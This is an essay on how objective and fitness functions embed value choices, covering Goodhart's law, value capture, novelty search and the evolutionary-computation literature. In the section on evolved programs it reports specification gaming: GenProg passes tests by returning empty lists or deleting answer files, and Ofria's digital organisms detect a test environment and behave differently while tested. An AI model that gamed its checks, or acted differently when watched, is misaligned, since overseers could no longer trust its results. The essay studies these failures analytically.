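# The values built into fitness functions and optimisation objectives, and whether they suit the systems they steer

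## How an objective function expresses values

Optimisation is the search among a set of possible decisions for the one that scores best on some measure. Mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union took it up during the Second World War to plan things like wood production and the use of air forces on limited budgets. People now use it to route delivery vans, diversify investment portfolios and train machine learning systems. The search is mathematical, but choosing the measure requires somebody to decide what counts as a better outcome. The search then finds whatever raises the score, whether or not anybody wanted it.

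The general problem, as Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, define it, has this form:

maximise *f*(*x*), subject to *g*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 and *h*ⱼ(*x*) = 0.

Here *x* is the decision, a list of numbers the decision-maker controls, such as how many vans to send out or what to charge. The objective function, *f*, is the formula the optimiser tries to maximise (or, in other problems, minimise). The *g*'s and *h*'s are constraints, conditions that every acceptable decision must meet, whatever its value of *f*. The usual example is a budget, which requires that spending minus the budget not exceed zero. The decisions that meet all the constraints form the feasible set, and the solution is the member of that set with the highest *f*.

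The objective has different names in different fields. In an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes random changes to them and breeds from the better ones, the objective is called the fitness function, and it determines which candidates reproduce. In statistics and machine learning, the objective is most often a loss, a number to minimise, usually some measure of prediction error. For example, fitting a straight line to data by least squares is an optimisation problem with no constraints, in which the decision is the line's slope and intercept and the loss is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the observations. Many objectives also contain a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A school that wants educated pupils uses examination marks as a proxy because it cannot measure education directly.

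### Reading the values off a formula

A reader can learn a good deal about the values in an objective function from its formula. The formula specifies what is counted and in what unit, the rate at which one good is traded for another, and how outcomes are added up over people and over time. It also shows what the designers made a constraint and what they left out.

A delivery firm's route planner might minimise 2 × minutes of delay + 5 × litres of fuel. This is a weighted sum, a single score made by multiplying each quantity by a fixed weight and adding the results. The ratio of the weights sets the exchange rate between the goals. Here it is 5/2, so saving a litre of fuel is worth 2.5 minutes of delay. A slow route with 30 minutes of delay and 4 litres of fuel scores 60 + 20 = 80, and a fast one with 20 minutes and 7 litres scores 40 + 35 = 75. The planner therefore picks the fast route,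 using three more litres to save ten minutes. If the weight on fuel rises from 5 to 8, the scores become 92 and 96, and the planner picks the slow route. Doubling both weights would not change the choice, because only their ratio matters. The exchange rate also depends on the units, so if a programmer starts recording delay in hours without adjusting the weights, a litre becomes worth 2.5 hours.

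No employee of the firm need ever have believed that a litre is worth 2.5 minutes. Somebody may have typed in a 2 and a 5 because the resulting routes looked sensible. The rate is there all the same, and it governs every trip. (Some compromises lie out of reach of a weighted sum whatever the weights, which is a separate difficulty for the people who set them.)

Combining the welfare of several people into one score involves another kind of choice. Suppose the welfare of two people, on a scale where more is better, is (9, 1) under one policy and (4, 4) under another. The sum ranks the first policy higher, 10 against 8. The minimum ranks the second higher, 4 against 1, and so does the product, 16 against 9. With the sum, it makes no difference who gets an extra unit. With the minimum, only the worst-off person's position counts, so (4, 4) beats even (3, 1000). The product falls between the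 two. Starting from (9, 1), one more unit for the worse-off person doubles the score from 9 to 18, while one more for the better-off person raises it only to 10. Economists call such a rule a welfare function, and Laufer and colleagues note that designers who merge several goals into one objective often end up defining one. The choice of whom to include matters as much as the rule, because a third person whom the policy harms but the objective leaves out has no effect on any of these scores.

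Adding up goods over time requires a discount rate, the percentage by which a good loses value for each year of waiting. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from the 2026 book *The Score*, imagines putting $1,000 into a chocolate factory today for a return of $1,100 next year. At a rate of 5 per cent, the $1,100 is worth about $1,048 today, so the investment is worthwhile, but at 20 per cent it is worth about $917, so the investment is not. (Nguyen gives $880, which comes from subtracting a fifth instead of dividing by 1.2, but the conclusion is the same.) The rate makes a much larger difference over longer spans. A benefit of $1 million a hundred years from now is worth about $370,000 today at 1 per cent, and about $7,600 at 5 per cent. Nguyen regards the rate as entirely a value decision. That seems slightly too strong, since part of a discount rate can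 be factual, such as the interest the money would earn elsewhere, though the part that marks down people's welfare merely because they live later is a value decision.

Designers who care about something can put it in the objective or make it a constraint, and the choice affects the result. No gain in the score can justify breaching a constraint, and once a solution satisfies it, doing better adds nothing to the score. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a housing developer who must include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats. The profit-maximising building will tend to contain exactly that number. They also compare two ways for a city to run its transport. Private companies could maximise profit, on condition that they provide some level of access to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and cost,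 but they can leave poor neighbourhoods with very different bus services. Designers can also err by making an objective of something that should be a constraint, since if safety were a car maker's only objective, the best car would be one that never moved.

An objective function gives no weight to anything its designers leave out. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions, because the formula does not include working conditions. The formula is the same whether the company overlooked them or chose to ignore them, and, as Laufer and colleagues observe, only evidence about the people who designed it can show which happened.

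Even a loss function that only measures prediction error expresses values, because it ranks mistakes. Suppose a model must predict the data 1, 2 and 9 with a single number. Under squared error the best choice is the mean, 4, with a total loss of 9 + 4 + 25 = 38, whereas predicting 2 gives 1 + 0 + 49 = 50. Under absolute error the best choice is the median, 2, with a loss of 1 + 0 + 7 = 8, whereas predicting 4 gives 3 + 2 + 5 = 10. Squared error treats one miss of 7 as being as bad as forty-nine misses of 1, so it pulls the prediction towards the outlier. If the numbers are minutes of waiting for an ambulance, a service that most wants to avoid the rare long wait has reason to prefer 4, and one that wants to be about right for the typical caller has reason to prefer 2. The data cannot determine which loss to use, and Laufer and colleagues remark that designers may choose one simply because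 it is easy to compute with.

### Where the choices enter

Values can also be found outside the formula. Laufer and colleagues describe what they call the life cycle of an optimisation. People first model a situation by defining the decision to be made, the objective and the constraints. They then measure the quantities in the model, compute a solution and apply it, which changes the world that the next round of measurement records. The paper identifies six problems in this cycle that designers tend to neglect.

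Three of these problems arise in modelling. First, the designers may misspecify values, by omitting them or by confusing objectives with constraints, as above. Second, they may draw the boundary of the decision badly. A transport authority that sets the number of car-pool lanes first and the toll separately afterwards ignores that each affects how many people drive and how many share. Designers can also draw the boundary badly in time. The predictive policing software PredPol used historical data to recommend where police should patrol, and later studies modelled how such recommendations can reinforce themselves, because officers go where the records show crime and what they find there feeds the next recommendation. Third, designers may forget that an organisation contains several agents with different interests. A board with no union members may use the year's earnings to pay a dividend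 that pleases investors, but if the union gains seats, "the best use of earnings" may come to mean higher wages.

The fourth problem comes from measurement, and the paper's best example of it is from finance. Practitioners found that Harry Markowitz's method for choosing the portfolio with the best expected return for its risk did worse than human judgement, and worse even than dividing the money equally. The method's inputs were estimates. An asset whose return has been overestimated looks like a bargain, so the optimiser buys a lot of it, and the "optimal" portfolio fills up with the assets whose estimates are most wrong.

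The fifth problem is computational. Many realistic optimisation problems are too hard to solve exactly, so analysts relax them (replace them with an easier problem, typically by enlarging the feasible set) or accept an approximate answer. A good approximation algorithm guarantees that its answer lies within some factor of the true optimum. An analyst who works without such a guarantee and still calls the result "optimal" may be far from the best answer without knowing it.

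The sixth problem is the use of the word "optimal" as a justification. Changing "minimise" to "maximise" in a model replaces the best available solution with the worst, yet each is optimal for its own problem. More generally, one can make any decision the solution to some optimisation problem by narrowing the feasible set enough and framing the objective to suit. So a decision's optimality does not justify it until someone has defended the objective. The paper does not count how often the six problems occur, and several of its examples are toy cases, but this last point is a matter of logic and does not depend on such evidence.

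### Misstated and unsuitable objectives

Laufer and colleagues file a good many failures under "misspecified values". It helps to split them, because the remedies have little in common.

When an objective misstates its designers' aim, an optimiser can score well without achieving that aim. Suppose the delivery firm calculates its delay only from parcels that arrive. The planner can then improve its score by never sending a van to the outlying farms. Nobody at the firm wanted this, and they would change the formula once they saw the routes.

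An objective is unsuitable when it expresses what its designers chose, but that choice is wrong for the people or the system it affects. Suppose the firm means to count only delay and fuel, counts both correctly, and the planner sends lorries past a primary school at half past eight. The formula has no error, and the managers could look at the routes and say that this is what they asked for. The parents object to the choice of what to count, so correcting the formula would not resolve their complaint. They need some say in that choice, or an outside rule that keeps lorries off the street.

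The test of whether an objective is misstated or unsuitable is how its designers react to a high-scoring result they did not foresee. The shirt company's objective was misstated if its managers would be appalled to learn about the factory, and unsuitable if they would not care. The test is rough, because designers may disagree among themselves or may never have had an intention definite enough for the result to violate. After a scandal, they also have every reason to describe a deliberate choice as a mistake.

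Goodhart's law helps explain why even careful people so often misstate objectives. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." At the delivery firm's depots, for example, the share of parcels delivered before noon might track customer satisfaction because well-run depots are both prompt and careful. If the firm started paying managers by that share, drivers might start leaving parcels in hedges just before noon. The share would rise without satisfaction rising, because good management had linked the two and the bonus would reward only early delivery.

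Goodhart's law does not require cheating. Nobody gamed Markowitz's method, but choosing the highest score out of many still selected cases where the score was too high. The law concerns measures that stop tracking what they were meant to measure, but an unsuitable objective can do harm even when its measures remain accurate, as when a formula that correctly measures minutes and litres sends lorries past a school.

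### Whether a learning algorithm must carry values

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether social and ethical values should influence scientific inference, and some have recently extended the argument to machine learning. Both sides accept that values affect which problems people use learning algorithms to solve, but they disagree about whether values should influence the inference itself.

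In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer, indifferent to money and reputation, could not build a value-free algorithm for use on real decisions. Any finite set of observations fits indefinitely many general conclusions, so an algorithm needs assumptions that go beyond the data. Defenders of the value-free ideal reply that these assumptions can be purely epistemic, guided only by values aimed at truth, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency. Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, denies that anyone can separate epistemic values from the others. In 1992, for example, the American drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien after trials that did not account for average metabolic differences between men and women. One dose for everybody was the simpler assumption, but twenty years later researchers found that doctors were prescribing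 women nearly twice what they should have had. Johnson argues that in a setting that treats the male body as the standard, a preference for simplicity brings in that standard too.

Johnson's other argument is based on what philosophers call inductive risk. Every predictor is sometimes wrong, and how often it can acceptably be wrong depends on how much harm the errors do. A program that recognises human shapes with 70 per cent accuracy is good enough to switch on office lights, but one that keeps a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians should be close to perfect. Johnson rejects the common reply that a program need only report probabilities and can leave the decision to others. She argues that a probability can be wrong too, and that people act on it. American judges, for example, receive reoffending scores from a program called COMPAS, and she cites evidence that scores of this type sway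 rulings.

J. B. Biddle, who has also written about predicting reoffending, takes a similar view and finds value-laden choices in at least six stages: framing the problem, selecting data, balancing accuracy against explainability, defining fairness, choosing the form of the output, and deciding how open to be about the system once it is in use.

Sterkenburg partly disagrees in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft dated December 2025 that sets out Biddle's stages and responds to Johnson's argument. He objects that the argument moves too fast from "the data do not suffice" to "values fill the gap", when much of what fills it is belief about the subject, but he does not claim that algorithms are value-free. In 1989, for example, Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a neural network for reading handwritten digits around what they knew about shapes, such as that a feature detector useful in one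 part of an image is likely to be useful in another, and that small shifts and distortions should not alter the reading. These are claims about images, and the researchers built them in to make the network accurate. The general rule behind the training, choosing the model with the fewest errors on the examples, also has a mathematical defence. If the class of available models is simple enough, and the examples are numerous and come independently from the same source as future cases, the rule will very probably pick a model nearly as good as the best in the class. And if one doubts, as David Hume did, that anything can justify reasoning from past to future, then social values cannot justify it either.

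Yet values of some kind come in when engineers turn the theory into a working program. The natural loss for a digit reader is the number of digits it gets wrong. But the usual training method adjusts the network in small steps that follow the slope of the loss, and a count of errors has no usable slope, so LeCun's group used mean squared error instead. That choice was workable, but the pursuit of truth didn't require it. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such convenience belongs with social and ethical values. He also sets aside inductive risk, which he acknowledges is generally considered the strongest argument on the other side.

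The two camps disagree less about objective functions than this suggests. Sterkenburg at first treats the choice of a loss as part of stating the problem, before any learning begins, but later concedes that the boundary is not so clear. Either way, people make the choice, and as with 1, 2 and 9, the data do not determine it. But as the dissent shows, people who choose an objective do not necessarily do so for social or political reasons, since they may have wanted a usable slope.

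### How a metric takes the place of a goal

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a process that changes people's goals, whereas in the cases so far only the formula went wrong. The paper opens with a relative of Nguyen's who took a long European holiday with two old friends who both wore Fitbits. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to put step counts first.

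Value capture begins when someone whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, typically a number. Then "the simplified version takes over", as Nguyen puts it in a spoken summary transcribed in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). Examples in *Value Capture* (2024) include likes and retweets, citation rates, ranked lists of schools and grade point averages. The proposed explanation is that crisp values have a competitive advantage over vague ones, both in a person's private reasoning and when that person has to justify something to others. On this account, merely using a number is harmless. A walker who watches her step count but ignores it on the night of the opera still has her own values.

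Putting a number on a value also hides the fact that anyone made a choice, an effect Nguyen calls objectivity laundering. In one form, correct arithmetic obscures the value judgement it starts from. A 1948 analysis for the US National Park Service set the value of recreation at 12.5 cents per visitor per day, a figure with no objective basis, and then did careful accounting with it. The other form replaces a rich quality with a simpler one that people can measure. Professional tasters score wine without food, because a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be overpowered by a peppery steak, and the scores would change with the dish. High scores sell wine, so winemakers have turned to big, fruity wines that score well but, by Nguyen's account, usually add little to a meal. People who grow up drinking these may never learn how well wine can go with food. Nguyen has no objection to large-scale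 measurement when the quality is stable across contexts, can be counted mechanically and involves no value judgement. Antibiotics come close to meeting these conditions, because they work in much the same way in most bodies and a laboratory can check whether the bacteria have gone.

The evidence is anecdotal and historical, so it shows that value capture happens but not how often. Value capture differs from Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops tracking what people want, but they still want it and so can notice the problem. In value capture, people come to want something different, even though the measure may stay accurate, as the Fitbits' step counts presumably did. This weakens the test for a misstated objective, which relies on designers remembering what they meant. A depot manager who once wanted satisfied customers but has spent five years watching the noon figure may see the parcels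 in the hedge and think nothing needs correcting.

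## Evolved creatures and programs, and the search for novelty

People who run evolutionary algorithms are less likely than the depot manager to forget what they wanted, because a badly written fitness function tends to produce something absurd. A researcher who asks for an animal that walks and gets a pole that falls over still knows that she wanted walking. Absurd results also make it unusually easy to see what the fitness function left out.

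An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly scores candidates, selects among them and makes random changes to produce offspring, which often mix material from two parents. In some recent systems, a language model writes the changes. A candidate may be program code, or a list of numbers from which the computer builds a robot's body or a lens. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the process to animal breeding and the fitness function to a funnel that directs the search.

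The population loses variety quickly because small advantages compound. If one variant leaves 10 per cent more offspring than its rivals in every generation, its numbers relative to theirs will grow about 117-fold in fifty generations. A trait that lowers the score even slightly tends to disappear, even if the researcher would have liked it.

### Four scores and what evolved under them

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for stories of experiments that had surprised them. They received 90 and published 32. The best known is that of Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved creatures out of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each creature had a small neural network that turned signals from its limbs into twisting forces at its joints, and the bodies and networks evolved together. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. He scored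 each creature on its average speed along the ground over a life of ten simulated seconds:

score = distance covered along the ground ÷ 10 seconds.

The creatures became tall and rigid, and they fell over. Falling scored well because it moved them without a single step. When a rigid pole 10 metres tall topples, its midpoint lands 5 metres from where it started, which is an average speed of half a metre per second over 10 seconds. Some of Sims's creatures also somersaulted and got further. His formula didn't account for the fact that an animal can keep walking, whereas a fall is soon over. He fixed the score by letting each creature collapse before measurement began, which removed the advantage of starting tall. Longer tests would also have helped, because over 100 seconds the pole's average speed drops to a twentieth of a metre per second, while a walker's stays the same.

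Peter Krcah, using a different simulator, bred creatures to jump and scored each one on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still. If weight is spread evenly, a 15-centimetre creature that jumps 7 centimetres raises its centre of gravity to 14.5 centimetres, so any tower taller than 29 centimetres scores higher without moving.

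Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower now scored almost nothing. Some of the creatures that evolved under the new score were extremely tall and, by their scores, jumped nearly ten times better than before. When he watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up. Because the foot had started lowest, its height was the score. Neither formula required the whole body to leave the ground, as it does in a jump. Lehman and colleagues report no third attempt. An alternative would be to score the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment, but a tall creature that pulled up its legs as it fell might do well on that too.

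Programs can evolve in the same way. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code. Its fitness function is the number of tests that the changed program passes, a measure developers now also use to reward AI agents. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, along with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The people who wrote the tests had human programmers in mind, and any human programmer takes it for granted that a sorted list contains the numbers that went in.

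In other GenProg experiments, researchers scored programs on how closely their output matched the right answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare, the test gave every program full marks. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none. In each case the researchers changed the score or banned the behaviour, and according to Lehman and colleagues they eventually got properly repaired programs.

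William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, like the buckyball, a hollow cage of sixty atoms. They had a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, so the algorithm scored each arrangement by the energy the model assigned to it, with lower energies scoring better. The algorithm achieved very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had not caught the case. Nothing in the score ruled out two atoms occupying the same place. No physicist would have proposed such an arrangement, so presumably nobody had checked what energy the model gave it. The physicists patched the model and the team ran the search again, but it found arrangements with excellent energies that broke a different physical law. The physicists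 then gave up the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that fitness functions often leave out what experts know implicitly, because some solutions are too ridiculous for an expert to think of forbidding. Marc Schoenauer ran into this problem when he tried to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. He used a standard criterion from geology and got layouts with very high scores, but an expert said that nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data could accept them. Patching the score after each absurd result may take a long time, as Punch found, because removing one can leave another with the highest score.

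These objectives were misstated rather than unsuitable, since the people who wrote them rejected the winners after looking at them. They had to look, because someone who saw only Krcah's figures might have thought that an excellent jumper had evolved.

A score can also go wrong when its formula is sound but the simulator produces false numbers. When Sims evolved swimmers, his simulator's movement calculations accumulated errors at high speed, and creatures that twitched small body parts very fast gained free energy from them. Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier, and got near-perfect scores almost at once. The controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, so it was recorded as zero and scored as a perfectly gentle stop. Both searches favoured solutions that exploited the simulator's errors, as Markowitz's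 method favoured overestimated assets.

The collection cannot show how often any of this happens, because its editors asked for surprises and chose the best. They say that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common surprise in the field. They also warn about hindsight, and each of these omissions does look obvious once someone has pointed it out.

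### Dropping the goal

Joel Lehman, one of the collection's organisers, had earlier worked with Kenneth Stanley on a more drastic response than repairing the score. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they propose that an evolutionary search should sometimes ignore its goal altogether.

Their complaint applies even to scores that state the goal correctly. A fitness function also has to rank half-finished candidates during the search, and it can do that badly even when it correctly identifies the best final result. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. To get free, one must first push the fingers together, which seems to make matters worse, so a score that rewarded pulling them apart would penalise the one move that works. They call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal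 in a reasonable time. A deceptive objective may still describe exactly what the designers want, and they may be right to want it.

The main experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall in different directions and four that showed roughly where the exit was. A neural network turned these signals into steering and speed. The natural fitness function is how close the robot is to the exit when its time runs out. But the mazes had dead ends close to the exit, and to get out, the robot had to move away from the exit for a while. A population scored on closeness tends to collect in a dead end, because any robot that starts along the correct route finishes further from the exit and has fewer offspring.

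Novelty search replaces closeness with a measure of how unusual a robot's behaviour is. The measure, which Lehman and Stanley call sparseness, is the average distance from the robot's behaviour to the *k* most similar behaviours on record:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + dist(*x*, *μ*₂) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)].

Here *x* is the new behaviour, *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ are its nearest neighbours, and *k* is the number of neighbours, which the researchers set by experiment. The record consists of the current population and an archive of past behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is usually just where it ends up. With *k* = 3, a robot that stops in a crowded dead end, with earlier stopping places 1, 2 and 3 metres away, scores 2. One that stops in an empty corridor, with its nearest neighbours 6, 8 and 10 metres away, scores 8 and is more likely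 to become a parent, even if the corridor is further from the exit. The program uses the goal only to decide when to stop, by checking whether any robot has got out.

Lehman and Stanley ran both searches with the same algorithm for evolving neural networks and changed only the score. Novelty search needed significantly fewer trials to reach the exit. In their first tests of the method, in 2008, the goal-based search almost always failed in the harder mazes, while novelty search succeeded nearly every time. In a second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, controllers evolved by novelty search made the robot walk significantly further than those evolved by the goal-based search.

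The two-legged robot shows how this can happen. A score for distance may favour robots that fall as far as possible, much as Sims's creatures did, and the search can get stuck there. Novelty search also rewards falling at first, but once the archive contains the different ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a time to do anything new. The search still has some direction. It tends to exhaust simple behaviours before it reaches complicated ones, because many different neural networks produce the same behaviour and the algorithm begins with small networks and enlarges them gradually.

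The result is striking, but Lehman and Stanley chose a maze that would deceive a goal-based search, and they say that novelty search does not work for every problem. It suits problems that limit the possible behaviours, as the walls of a maze do. Woolley and Stanley (2013) acknowledge in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* that it gets lost in problems without such limits.

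### Deciding which differences count

Novelty search needs no formula for the goal, but someone must still write one for the distance between behaviours. Lehman and Stanley say that this measure must be fitted to the problem, as a fitness function must. Woolley and Stanley consider the hardest part of the method to be describing behaviour in a form that a computer can compare.

If novelty search compares robots only by their final position, two robots that stop at the same spot count as identical, even if one steered cleanly and the other scraped along every wall. A researcher who minded the scraping could add collisions to the distance formula, but would then have to set an exchange rate between collisions and metres. If collisions count heavily, a robot that hits twice as many walls as any before it is very novel, so the search will breed robots that crash more than any earlier ones. Choosing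 a distance formula is therefore a value judgement about which differences deserve exploring.

Describing each robot by its final position was also a well-informed choice, since the exit is a position. If the researchers had counted each robot's left turns instead, the search could have produced robots with every possible count without many of them approaching the exit. Lehman and Stanley tested more detailed descriptions of behaviour in the maze, and novelty search kept its advantage. Other descriptions can therefore work too, at least if they are based on what a maze is for.

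Another option is to let people choose by taste, without a written objective. On the website Picbreeder, users evolve pictures by picking the ones they like from a set of fifteen, and they can carry on from pictures that others have published. Users evolved a recognisable skull in 74 generations and a butterfly in 90. Woolley and Stanley then made the skull an explicit target for the same algorithm and ran it 20 times, for 30,000 generations each, but it never reproduced the skull. They take this as evidence against explicit goals. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the algorithm had to reproduce one particular picture, while the users had not set out to find a skull and needed only to find something they liked.

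Their 2013 experiment makes a fairer comparison. A person watched the maze robots evolve, selected the promising ones, and could ask the computer for a burst of novelty search or of ordinary optimisation. This solved the mazes with a quarter to a third of the searching that novelty search alone needed. The person had a fairly good idea of what a promising robot looked like but didn't need to express it as a formula.

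Most later work has combined novelty with a performance score, in what researchers call quality-diversity methods. The most widely used, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best-scoring candidate in each. For maze robots, a cell might be a small patch of floor and the score might be how little energy the robot used to get there. A robot then competes only with others that stop on the same patch, so one that uses little energy to stop near the entrance cannot displace one that uses more to reach a far corner. Here too, the designers decide which differences should protect a candidate from competition.

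### Many goals at once

A later experiment suggests that the problem in the maze came less from having a goal than from adding everything up into one number. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) split the goal into parts and compared the result with MAP-Elites.

One of their problems was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit every square of the board exactly once. The obvious score is the number of squares visited before the knight breaks a rule, from 1 to 64. This score is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete one. Boldi and colleagues divided the board into regions and counted each region separately, which gave them 4, 16 or 64 scores instead of one. They picked parents by lexicase selection. The computer puts the scores in random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first score, then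 keeps the best of those on the second, and so on. It reshuffles the order for each new parent.

Suppose that three tours visit the following numbers of squares in the four quarters of the board: A (16, 10, 2, 0), B (9, 9, 9, 9) and C (0, 3, 12, 16). B has the highest total, 36 against 28 for A and 31 for C, so a search that ranks by total will rank it first. Lexicase selection never chooses B. A wins if either of the first two quarters is considered first, and C wins otherwise. The method therefore keeps specialists, including some partial solutions that ranking by total would discard. It is also biased against all-rounders, which does no harm in a search for knight's tours but would matter if the four numbers measured the welfare of four groups of people.

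With 16 or 64 scores, the method found longer tours than MAP-Elites. In a deceptive maze, the single-score version never reached the exit. MAP-Elites and all the versions with several scores did, and the versions with several scores got there sooner. Whether the researchers divided the score by region of the maze or by stage of the journey made little difference when the aim was to reach the exit, but success depended on that choice when the aim was to cover the whole maze.

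These are averages over ten runs on small problems, and Boldi and colleagues did not compare their method with novelty search. Their results still show that a search guided only by its goal can escape some deceptive traps, provided that it does not combine the parts of the goal into a total. Designers still have to decide how to divide the goal, though that may be easier than specifying in advance which behaviours count as different.

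### Eliminating the unacceptable without ranking the rest

Novelty search and its rivals all rank candidates by some measure. An older proposal is to discard the unacceptable candidates and treat the rest as equals. In *Viability Evolution*, Mattiussi and Floreano (2003) start from a distinction in Darwin, who wrote that two dogs in a famine struggle with each other for food, while a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against the drought. One dog has to do better than the other, but the plant only has to survive, however well its neighbour copes. Mattiussi and Floreano call the first case selection and the second elimination, and they argue that evolutionary algorithms have modelled only selection.

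Their example is the design of an amplifier. An engineer cares about its cost, gain, noise, efficiency and number of components, and specifies an acceptable range for each. A circuit is viable if it falls within every range, so the engineer doesn't have to decide how much noise to accept in exchange for more gain. The algorithm can start with loose ranges and tighten them as the population improves, and if too many circuits survive, it removes some at random.

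The argument for this is that the designers of a fitness function have to pretend to knowledge they lack, while making little use of something they often do know, which is roughly what performance is attainable. Everyone can agree that one amplifier is better than another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Most pairs are not like that, yet a single fitness score must rank every possible amplifier, which Mattiussi and Floreano remark would be an impressive feat even for the most knowledgeable engineer. An algorithm that only ranks will also always return a winner, however bad, whereas a population under elimination can die out. Mattiussi and Floreano count this as an advantage, because researchers can then infer that either their requirements or their method is wrong.

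The argument is persuasive against invented exchange rates, but the ranges express values too. If the rule is a gain of at least 100 at a cost of at most £10, a circuit with a gain of 5,000 that costs £10.50 is eliminated, while one that barely meets both limits survives. Elimination also doesn't supply the knowledge that was missing from the earlier scores. Punch's carbon atoms, all at one point, would have satisfied any upper limit on energy and survived until somebody thought of requiring a minimum distance between atoms.

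Evolution can also produce organisms that evade rules for eliminating them, as in Charles Ofria's case in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. His digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves. There was no fitness function, and the programs that copied themselves faster spread. Ofria wanted to study how they coped with frequent mutations, but mutations that sped up copying complicated this. So he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, which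 gave them a fair chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the real environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

### Whether natural fitness is a standard of success

Nobody writes a fitness function in nature. Biologists define the fitness of a type of organism as the number of offspring it can expect to leave, so they typically estimate it from observed outcomes. Mattiussi and Floreano point out that evolutionary algorithms do the reverse, assigning a fitness value first and then allocating offspring to match. Natural fitness cannot misstate a designer's objective, because it has no designer. But people often treat survival and reproduction as success, and it is fair to ask whether that is justified.

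The biologist McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, sets out the case that evolution has its own standard of success, then criticises it. The argument is that natural selection is largely competition, and the winners leave descendants. On this view, success is built into evolution as winning is built into tennis, so nobody has to bring in values from outside.

McShea replies that a neutral writer could simply speak of a trend. The word "success" implies approval, which requires a standard. Many people would hesitate to call a species successful if it spread by using up its surroundings and destroying its competitors, and the standard that makes them hesitate did not come from evolution. Evolution also promotes things other than winning. Even without selection, accidents accumulate and make lineages more different from one another and their parts more varied, so diversity and complexity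 tend to increase. Biologists have proposed long-term trends in body size, intelligence, energy use and much else. McShea sees no way to weight these against each other, and so no overall score by which one lineage is more successful than another.

He then lists six possible bases for a standard of value, taken from the political philosopher Robert McShea: God, reason, nature, culture, the individual and human nature. He thinks only two are usable in a study of evolutionary success. One is human nature, meaning whatever people in general approve of, allowing for differences in how they understand a situation. The other is nature, which "values" whatever evolution tends to promote, in a purely metaphorical sense. These two standards can disagree, and there is no further standard to settle the disagreement. A growing population is therefore no evidence that people are better off, and humans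 could succeed by nature's standard yet be miserable. He admits that the human standard is vague, because people often do not know what will make them happy. This limits what he can say about human success, but it does not support deriving a value judgement from natural selection alone.

The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument about progress in the London Review of Books in 1992. He accepts Darwin's explanation of how evolution works but objects to the idea of progress that came with it, which judges progress by the excellence of the species produced. Many later Darwinians judge that excellence by reproductive success.

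Sen first doubts that this yardstick is as simple as it looks. One type may do better than another in one environment and worse in a different one. Even in a single environment, *x* may outcompete *y*, and *y* outcompete *z*, without *x* being able to outcompete *z*, in which case none of the three is the fittest. And a species that has won has beaten only the rivals it faced. Natural selection therefore finds, at most, something that is locally best.

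Sen's deeper question is why reproductive success should count as progress at all. He imagines tyrants keeping people in inhuman conditions, where they evolve into useful slaves who survive doggedly and reproduce very fast. Judged by fitness, they have made great progress. Their fitness has been measured correctly, so anyone who denies that this is progress must think fitness is the wrong measure. Sen adds that people already do something very like this to the animals they eat. He would judge progress by the quality of the lives that creatures can lead, which natural selection promotes only where it coincides with leaving more descendants.

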